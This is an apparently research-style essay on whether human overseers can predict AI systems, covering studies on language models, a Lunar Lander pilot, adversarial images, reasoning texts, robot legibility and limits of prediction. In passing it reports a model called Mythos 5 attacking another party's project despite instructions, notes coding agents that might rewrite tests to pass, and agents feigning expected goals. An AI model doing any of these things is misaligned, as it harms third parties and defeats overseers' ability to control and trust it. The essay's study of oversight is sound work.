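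People's revised expectations of a model could be badly wrong. After people saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly work out an economic quantity, they became more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, which it failed. After it correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, they became more confident about a nearly identical puzzle, and it failed that too. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) reports that participants did quite well at generalising in this way about other people. Rambachan told MIT that people might improve as they use language models more.

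Vafa and colleagues also report that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. To compare eight models, they trained a small language model called BERT to predict people's revisions and used it in place of people. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

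This reversal is real but very small. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions each model failed. The score also divides out how often each model fails, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm overall. It does show that people were about as bad at predicting the failures of the best model of the time as those of a weak one.

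Experts may make the same mistake when they use language models as stand-ins for human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks as it would with a person.

### Predicting a lunar landing

In all of these experiments, people predicted answers or choices that they couldn't watch taking shape. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to live supervision, using *Lunar Lander*, a simple video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich watched recordings of landings. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed.

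A person had flown some of the landings, and a small neural network had flown the others. The network had learned through reinforcement learning, without human examples. People tend to steady the craft above the middle of the screen and then bring it down between the flags, whereas the network tended to fly outside the flags and then slide the craft along the ground into the space between them. The researchers chose recordings in which both pilots succeeded equally often, so participants couldn't do better on one pilot's landings just by knowing which pilot was better.

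Each participant first played 30 rounds, then predicted 20 landings by each pilot. Some knew which pilot they were watching and others didn't.

| What participants knew | Landing | Right about the human | Right about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pilot was flying | Successful | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| Which pilot was flying | Failed | 65.9% | 54.2% |
| Nothing about the pilot | Successful | 65.6% | 58.6% |
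| Nothing about the pilot | Failed | 66.2% | 57.5% |

The failures matter most to an overseer, and people who knew they were watching the AI correctly predicted only slightly more of its failures than a coin toss would. With 60% of the landings succeeding, their overall accuracy for the AI works out to just under 59%, slightly lower than if they had predicted success every time. These averages give a d′, the sensitivity measure used for basketball players, of about 0.4 for the AI and 0.9 for the human.

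The gap was about the same when participants didn't know which pilot was flying, so it must come from how the two pilots flew, not from what people believe about machines. In the button-pressing experiments, by contrast, describing a robot as intelligent or mechanical changed people's responses.

Participants didn't notice that the AI pilot was harder to predict than the human one. When asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave nearly the same number for both. Their estimate was about right for the AI and slightly too low for the human. An overseer who also missed this difference would have no reason to watch the AI more closely than a human pilot.

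#### Skill brought confidence but not accuracy

Kandul and colleagues found no sign that participants who landed more often in practice were better at predicting either pilot, including the human. If people simulated the pilots, playing well should have helped. Yet participants whose own success rate was 10 percentage points higher believed they had made about 2 percentage points more correct predictions.

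This is poor evidence against simulation, though, because hardly anyone had much skill. Participants landed only 10.5% of their attempts, and most never landed at all. An early advantage was hard to find even among college basketball players, so thirty rounds of an unfamiliar game were unlikely to produce one.

The experiment also can't show that failed simulation caused the gap. During practice, participants tried to land the craft themselves and watched the results. Since people tend to fly in similar ways, this gave them 30 examples of roughly the human style and none of the network's. They were less able to do what the network did and less used to seeing it, and either could have contributed to the gap. They also received no feedback on their predictions, so they couldn't learn which of the network's odd approaches usually worked.

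The network's landings might also be harder for anyone to predict. When a person has steadied the craft above the flags, an observer can already see much of what will decide the landing. If the network still has to slide the craft sideways, the decisive part may come after the clip ends. A computer program predicting from the same clips would show how much of the gap is due to this, but Kandul and colleagues did not include one. The same problem affected the experiments on robots that stop abruptly.

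A better test would teach one group to land by sliding, and have another group predict what the network does in recordings and check each answer. If only the first group got better at predicting the network, that would be strong evidence for simulation. If both improved equally, as the two groups of dart players did, overseers could learn to predict the network without being able to fly like it.

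The experiment still shows that a different way of reaching the same goal was enough to make the AI harder to predict. This was true even though the pilot was a small program playing a simple game, and people had to predict only success or failure after seeing at least half of each landing.

### Guessing how a machine will misread a picture

Some researchers have argued that people are better at foreseeing a machine's mistakes than these results suggest. Their evidence comes from *adversarial images*, which are designed to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. Some look like meaningless patterns, but the program labels them as familiar objects with high confidence. These mistakes seem as non-humanlike as any.

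Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 such patterns, which had fooled AlexNet, a program from 2012. They asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which of two labels AlexNet had chosen for each pattern. The other label came from a different picture. People guessed correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When people had to choose from all 48 labels at once, 88% of them still did better than chance.

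In another version, Zhou and Firestone didn't mention the machine and asked people what each picture showed. People's answers matched AlexNet's just as well. This suggests that people could predict AlexNet to some extent because a golden blob looks a little like a bagel to them too, not because they had worked out how a machine sees. If so, the result is good news for overseers who rely on their own perception, since they may be able to understand why a system made even a strange-looking mistake.

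Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement than the percentages suggest. Participants chose from 48 labels and counted as doing better than chance if they matched AlexNet on just two of the 48 pictures. About 45% of people guessing at random would have met this standard. On average, participants matched AlexNet on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half or more. The average was almost identical whether people tried to think like a machine (10.1%) or just said what they saw (10.0%).

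Much of the agreement came from a few pictures that resembled the label AlexNet gave them, such as one of a chain-link fence. For many others, people seemed to be ruling out labels that didn't fit the colours or shapes. Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing harder alternatives. AlexNet had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve as a volcano, so they offered people "volcano", "missile", "table lamp" and "lighter", all of which can contain such a curve. People picked AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when they were harder, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

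Overseers may therefore find it much easier to foresee a mistake when they have a short list of possible mistakes to choose from. Someone asked whether AlexNet would mistake the orange curve for a volcano or a penguin could probably answer correctly, but would have little chance of guessing the answer without those options. Overseers usually have to predict a system's mistakes without such a list.

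## Which supervision tasks depend on simulation, and what can replace it

Supervision tasks vary in difficulty. Some overseers have seconds to foresee one action out of many, while others only have to judge work the system has already finished. Similarly, it is much easier to pick AlexNet's wrong label for an image from two options, such as "volcano" and "penguin", than to name it unaided.

### How much each task depends on prediction

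Stepping in live depends on prediction the most. A programmer who wants to stop a coding agent from deleting a file has to see the deletion coming. How likely it must seem before they act depends on the costs. If a needless stop costs C and the harmful action costs H, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H).

If a needless stop would waste 10 minutes and the deletion would waste 10 hours, the programmer should stop the agent whenever a deletion seems more than about 1.6% likely, even if they don't expect one. But a programmer who imagines an honest colleague in the agent's place may put the chance far below that. Watching closely may not help much either. In the lunar lander study, people who had seen at least half of each landing predicted the AI's failures only slightly more often than they would have by tossing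 a coin.

Overseers who approve a plan beforehand have less to predict about the agent, because the plan lists its next steps. They mainly have to predict what those steps will do, which requires knowing about the files, customers or patients involved. But plans have gaps. A plan to "make the failing test pass" doesn't specify whether the agent will fix the program or rewrite the test, and few plans cover what happens when a step fails. Overseers who fill these gaps by asking what they themselves would do are simulating again. A technical limit works better, because if the software blocks all edits to the test files, nobody has to predict whether the agent will try one. An instruction is less reliable, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after researchers told it not to.

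| Task | What the overseer has to predict | What could reduce the need |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in live | The system's next actions, early enough to stop them | Technical limits, slower actions, behaviour that is easy to read |
| Approving a plan | The effects of the listed steps, and what the system will do where the plan has gaps | More detailed plans, technical limits |
| Reading a system's reasoning | Which of the written thoughts the system will act on | Testing what happens when the reasoning changes |
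| Checking a finished result | Nothing about the system, if the check covers everything that matters | Not needed |

European law will soon require several of these tasks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too readily.

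The article doesn't explicitly require overseers to predict what a system will do next, but they need some expectation of its performance to notice when it does something unexpected, and they must press a stop button in time for it to help. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the article adds a check on the result. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

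Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists it among the duties the Commission proposed to delay. Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Another law firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

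### Whether people can follow a system's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer who reads it might not need to simulate the system. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers understand how a model uses this text.

They collected 30 reasoning texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving 15 school maths problems. They then deleted one sentence, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the later sentence's original version. The models always picked their most probable next word, so random variation couldn't explain the change.

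Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four sentences researchers had deleted from a model's reasoning. Each question showed the reasoning up to a later sentence, along with the start of what the model wrote instead after the deletion. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer, had a technical background or used AI more often did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

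Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that something about Qwen3's reasoning led them to the wrong answers. One of the paper's illustrations shows how this could happen. In a problem where James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the sentence to be explained is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The natural choice is an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but deleting it made little difference, probably because the model could still read the length in the problem. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started its next one with "So first, maybe I should find".

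The example also shows that this test is fragile. The model may have taken the same steps in a different order and given the length of the sprint a sentence later. The test would count this as a change even if the calculation stayed the same. It would also miss a fact that the model used but that appeared twice, because deleting either copy would change nothing. Participants may therefore have understood what mattered to the solution without being able to tell what triggered the next sentence.

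Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language very differently from people, but they didn't test anyone on reasoning written by humans. That comparison would be difficult because researchers can't delete one sentence from a person's thoughts and rerun the rest. Without the comparison, the low scores might only show that the task is hard.

Overseers also usually read reasoning to find out what an agent is about to do. If a coding agent writes that it is about to rewrite a test, they can stop it without knowing which earlier sentence led to that decision. Causes matter more when overseers want to predict what the agent would do in a different situation. For example, a reader of Mythos 5's reasoning could easily have concluded that evidence the maintainer was real would stop the attack, but the attack continued despite such evidence.

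### Whether explanations help people predict

Hong and Roth (2026) tested this kind of generalisation directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of it. The volunteers did this first without an explanation and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

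Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain this small could be due to chance, or to seeing the questions a second time. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This could weaken live supervision, because overseers who feel sure of what a system will do may watch it less closely.

Explanations helped most when they included a rule that also covered the new question, but they could also mislead. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

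Accuracy depended much more on how the researchers had altered the question. When they changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time even without an explanation, and many expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. When the new question reversed an assumption of the original, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. Even with an explanation, people did worst when the system's earlier answer was no longer a good guide, which is the kind of change that would matter most to an overseer.

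### Checking a result however the system found it

An overseer who can check a system's result directly doesn't need to predict the system or follow its reasoning. A mathematical discovery from July 2026 shows how well this can work.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains the conjecture's stronger claim that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map.

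Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone can check the map.

1. Differentiate each of its three polynomials with respect to each of the three variables, which gives nine expressions.
2. Compute the determinant of these nine expressions. All the variables cancel out, leaving −2.
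3. Put three particular points into the map. All three give the same output.

Three different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, although the two-dimensional case remains open. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code that check the counterexample. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

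Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation of its answer. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the polynomials, but not why the coefficients have their particular values. The result is still just as certain, and mathematicians can rely on it even if they could never have predicted or imitated how the AI found it.

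Software can check much longer arguments. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the result with a program called Isabelle. AI helped them prepare the proof, but this is no reason to doubt it, because Isabelle accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. To help with this, Ramos and colleagues also proved that the entries in their determinant are the derivatives of the map.

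### Where no such check exists

Few tasks come with a fully reliable check. Software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and a coding agent may be able to rewrite them. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. An employer who hires an applicant on an AI system's recommendation may need months to find out how good the choice was, and will never see how the rejected applicants would have done.

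Checking the result also doesn't show what the system did to get it. The AISI researchers could easily have checked whether Mythos 5 had retrieved the protected data, but that wouldn't have revealed that it attacked someone else's project along the way. Finding a counterexample takes only calculation, so little can go wrong before somebody checks it, but an agent with internet access can do damage long before it has a result to check.

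People can also misjudge results they can see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding it. The paper also cites a more recent case in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

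### Behaviour that is easy to read

Where overseers do have to predict a system, its designers can try to make it more predictable. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable robot motion from legible robot motion, as described in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026). A movement is *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if it quickly reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it.

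When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, the most predictable path is a straight line. But an observer can't tell which cup it is heading for until late in the movement. If the robot curves away from the other cup early on, its path is longer but more legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for the legibility of a path ξ that takes time T:

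legibility(ξ) = ∫₀ᵀ P(g* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

P(g* | ξ up to t) is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal g* after watching until time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. In an invented example, a reach has four equal parts with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an observer watching the straight reach assigns probabilities of 50%, 50%, 70% and 95% to the right cup, the reach's legibility is about 0.59. If the probabilities for the curved reach are 60%, 90%, 95% and 99%, its legibility is about 0.80.

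*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that making a movement more legible can make it less predictable. An overseer who already knows the goal and is looking for faults might mistake the curve of a legible path for one. Distraction also changes how legible motion affects people who meet a robot in a hallway, as *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers had hardly studied how legible motion affects the quality of the corrections people give robots.

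Software agents can be legible too. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people watched AI players take four to eight steps across a grid and guessed which of two goals each was heading for. They guessed right about 55% to 60% of the time when the AI took the shortest path, and did about equally badly when it imitated human players' moves. If people read others by simulating them, the human-like player should have been easier to read. But a few steps on a small grid may reveal little about anyone's goal, so this is only weak evidence against simulation.

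The researchers then trained AI players to choose moves that would lead an observer to infer the right goal, according to a model of how people make such inferences. This made people significantly more accurate at inferring the goal. The training worked best when the model assumed that observers expect the AI to move like a typical person rather than take the shortest path, which fits the evidence for anthropomorphic projection.

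In another experiment, 400 people had to reach the same type of goal as an AI partner without communicating. They did best with an AI that took into account what they would infer from its moves. In one layout, this AI moved up to show that it was heading for a star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also reached the star. A version trained only with copies of itself gave no clear signal, and only 5 of its 13 partners reached the matching goal.

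These gains didn't require anyone to become better at predicting AI. But Yu and colleagues could reward the AI for revealing its goal only because they had chosen the goal themselves. Developers can't do this with a goal that an agent picked up in training without their knowledge. Such an agent might even learn to behave as if it had the goal its overseers expect.

### Teaching people a system's concepts

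Professional tennis players may have learned to cope with left-handers by studying them on video. Chess players have tried the more ambitious task of learning ideas from AlphaZero, a program much stronger than they are. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns behind its plans, and kept those that were missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

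Four of the world's best grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, with its calculated lines as explanation, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
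| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn left a weakness that would make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

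Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Not every lesson worked; for one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

The scores may also understate how well the players could have predicted AlphaZero, because the players had to give the move they thought best. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose a more familiar one. An overseer only has to predict the system's move, even if they would choose a different one themselves.

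Lessons like these should help people make predictions, whatever method they use, because they add to both people's knowledge and their own skills. But learning from a few examples of unfamiliar play takes great skill, and the researchers had already discarded concepts that seemed hard to teach. A typical overseer of a coding agent may be much further behind the system than a grandmaster is behind AlphaZero.

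### Correcting for an overseer's mistaken beliefs

If overseers can't avoid misjudging a system, developers might still be able to correct for the mistakes. Lang and Forré work out how to do this when developers train an AI system on people's scores of its work. If developers know that an evaluator thought the robot hand was holding the ball, they can treat the score as praise for grasping the ball rather than for being in front of it.

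In their theory, people judge work by its *features*. For each piece of work ξ, λ(ξ) lists how much of each feature it really has. When the evaluator sees an observation o of the work, ε(o) lists how much of each feature they believe it has. R lists how much they value each feature. The real value of the work and the evaluator's score are then

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A *human belief model* consists of the set of features, the functions λ and ε, and the set of values that R could have.

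In one of their examples, someone scores programs on four features, which are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. With invented values for R of −5, −2, 1 and 3, the scores would be:

| Program | Security holes noticed | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

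Program D has a security hole that the evaluator missed, so its true value is −2. From the evaluator's scores, developers can work out that validity is worth 3, a syntax error −2 and simplicity 1. They learn nothing about the value of a security hole, because the evaluator never believed that a program had one. Any value would fit the scores, even a positive one, and a system trained on a positive value would learn to add security holes.

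Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty about the real value of the work the *ambiguity*, and a belief model with no ambiguity *complete*. Suppose the evaluator also scores a program E that has the same features as D, but this time notices the hole and gives the program −2. Developers who know what the evaluator noticed in each program can now work out that a hole is worth −5. Developers who assume that the evaluator noticed everything couldn't explain why programs with the same features scored 3 and −2. Their best estimate of the hole's value would be −2.5, half the real penalty.

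This method works only if someone knows what the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement. They show that developers can use a different belief model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of real values and scores that the true one allows. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the right values. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this is only a proposal so far. The method also can't help someone who has to intervene in real time, because it interprets a person's judgement only after they have made it.

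### AI systems that predict other AI systems

Overseers could also have another AI system predict what the policy will do. That system could study thousands of recorded runs, which no person has time for, and its predictions wouldn't be limited to things a human would do. But there is little direct evidence that this works.

Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to two language models as well as to people. Explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two predicting models, about 15 for the stronger one and 2 for people. But the predicting models could decline to predict when they thought the answer didn't follow, so part of their gain may come from declining less often. They also weren't clearly better than people at the task. When the altered question included extra facts, the stronger model was right 63% of the time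 without an explanation, while people were right 76% of the time on a smaller set of questions.

An AI's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people had answered. If people and AI systems make different mistakes, an overseer could look more closely at cases where the two disagree. Two AI systems trained on similar text might make the same mistakes, in which case a second system would add little.

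Overseers could check how often an AI predictor is right without understanding how it works, just as mathematicians could check the counterexample. But they could do this only in situations that have already come up, so a good record in ordinary use might be weak evidence of the predictor's accuracy in new ones.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Even an observer who knows what a system is trying to achieve, and has complete records of its situations, decisions and results in the training environment, can't always predict what it will do in a changed environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for a system that always chooses what it believes will work best and is *grounded*, meaning it knows exactly what its decisions do in the training environment. Together, these assumptions make prediction easier than it usually is.

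In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. Of these, half recovered with treatment 0 and all recovered with treatment 1. Among the other patients, a third recovered, whichever treatment they received. The hospital now wants to use the system for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The training data is compatible with at least two beliefs the system might have about these new patients.

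| What the system might believe | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second possibility | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Both are possible because the records don't show what happens to people when a drug improves their otherwise poor blood pressure. The system could believe anything about these people and still have acted the same way in training.

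More informative records can rule out a choice. Suppose a share p of the training patients had good blood pressure and recovered at the same rates as before. At worst, the system believes that treatment 1 would cure only these patients, a share of p. At best, it believes that treatment 0 would cure half of them and everyone else, a share of p/2 + (1 − p). The observer can be certain that the system won't choose treatment 0 if

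p > p/2 + (1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for an overseer if the decision they can rule out is the dangerous one.

If the system knows that something has changed but nobody knows how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long they have watched. The same is true if the system pursues its own goal, which might be unrelated to the one the observer measures. Small errors in the system's knowledge of its training environment make its decisions harder to predict, but they don't make the records useless.

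These limits apply to any prediction of a system from its behaviour alone, including one made by an AI. People who simulate the medical system may not notice the problem, because they would use their own beliefs about the second drug and get a definite answer. That answer is right only if the system's beliefs lead to the same choice. A predictor can similarly fill the gap with learned knowledge, for example by assuming that a system trained on medical textbooks believes what they contain.

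Such assumptions may often be right. The proofs establish only what an observer can be certain of, because they treat every belief that fits the records as possible, however strange. They don't estimate how often a sensible guess would be wrong. Observers can also narrow the possibilities by learning what causes what in the new environment, or by watching the system in several environments. In the medical example, the hospital could first test the system on a small group of patients who take the second drug, with a doctor approving each treatment.
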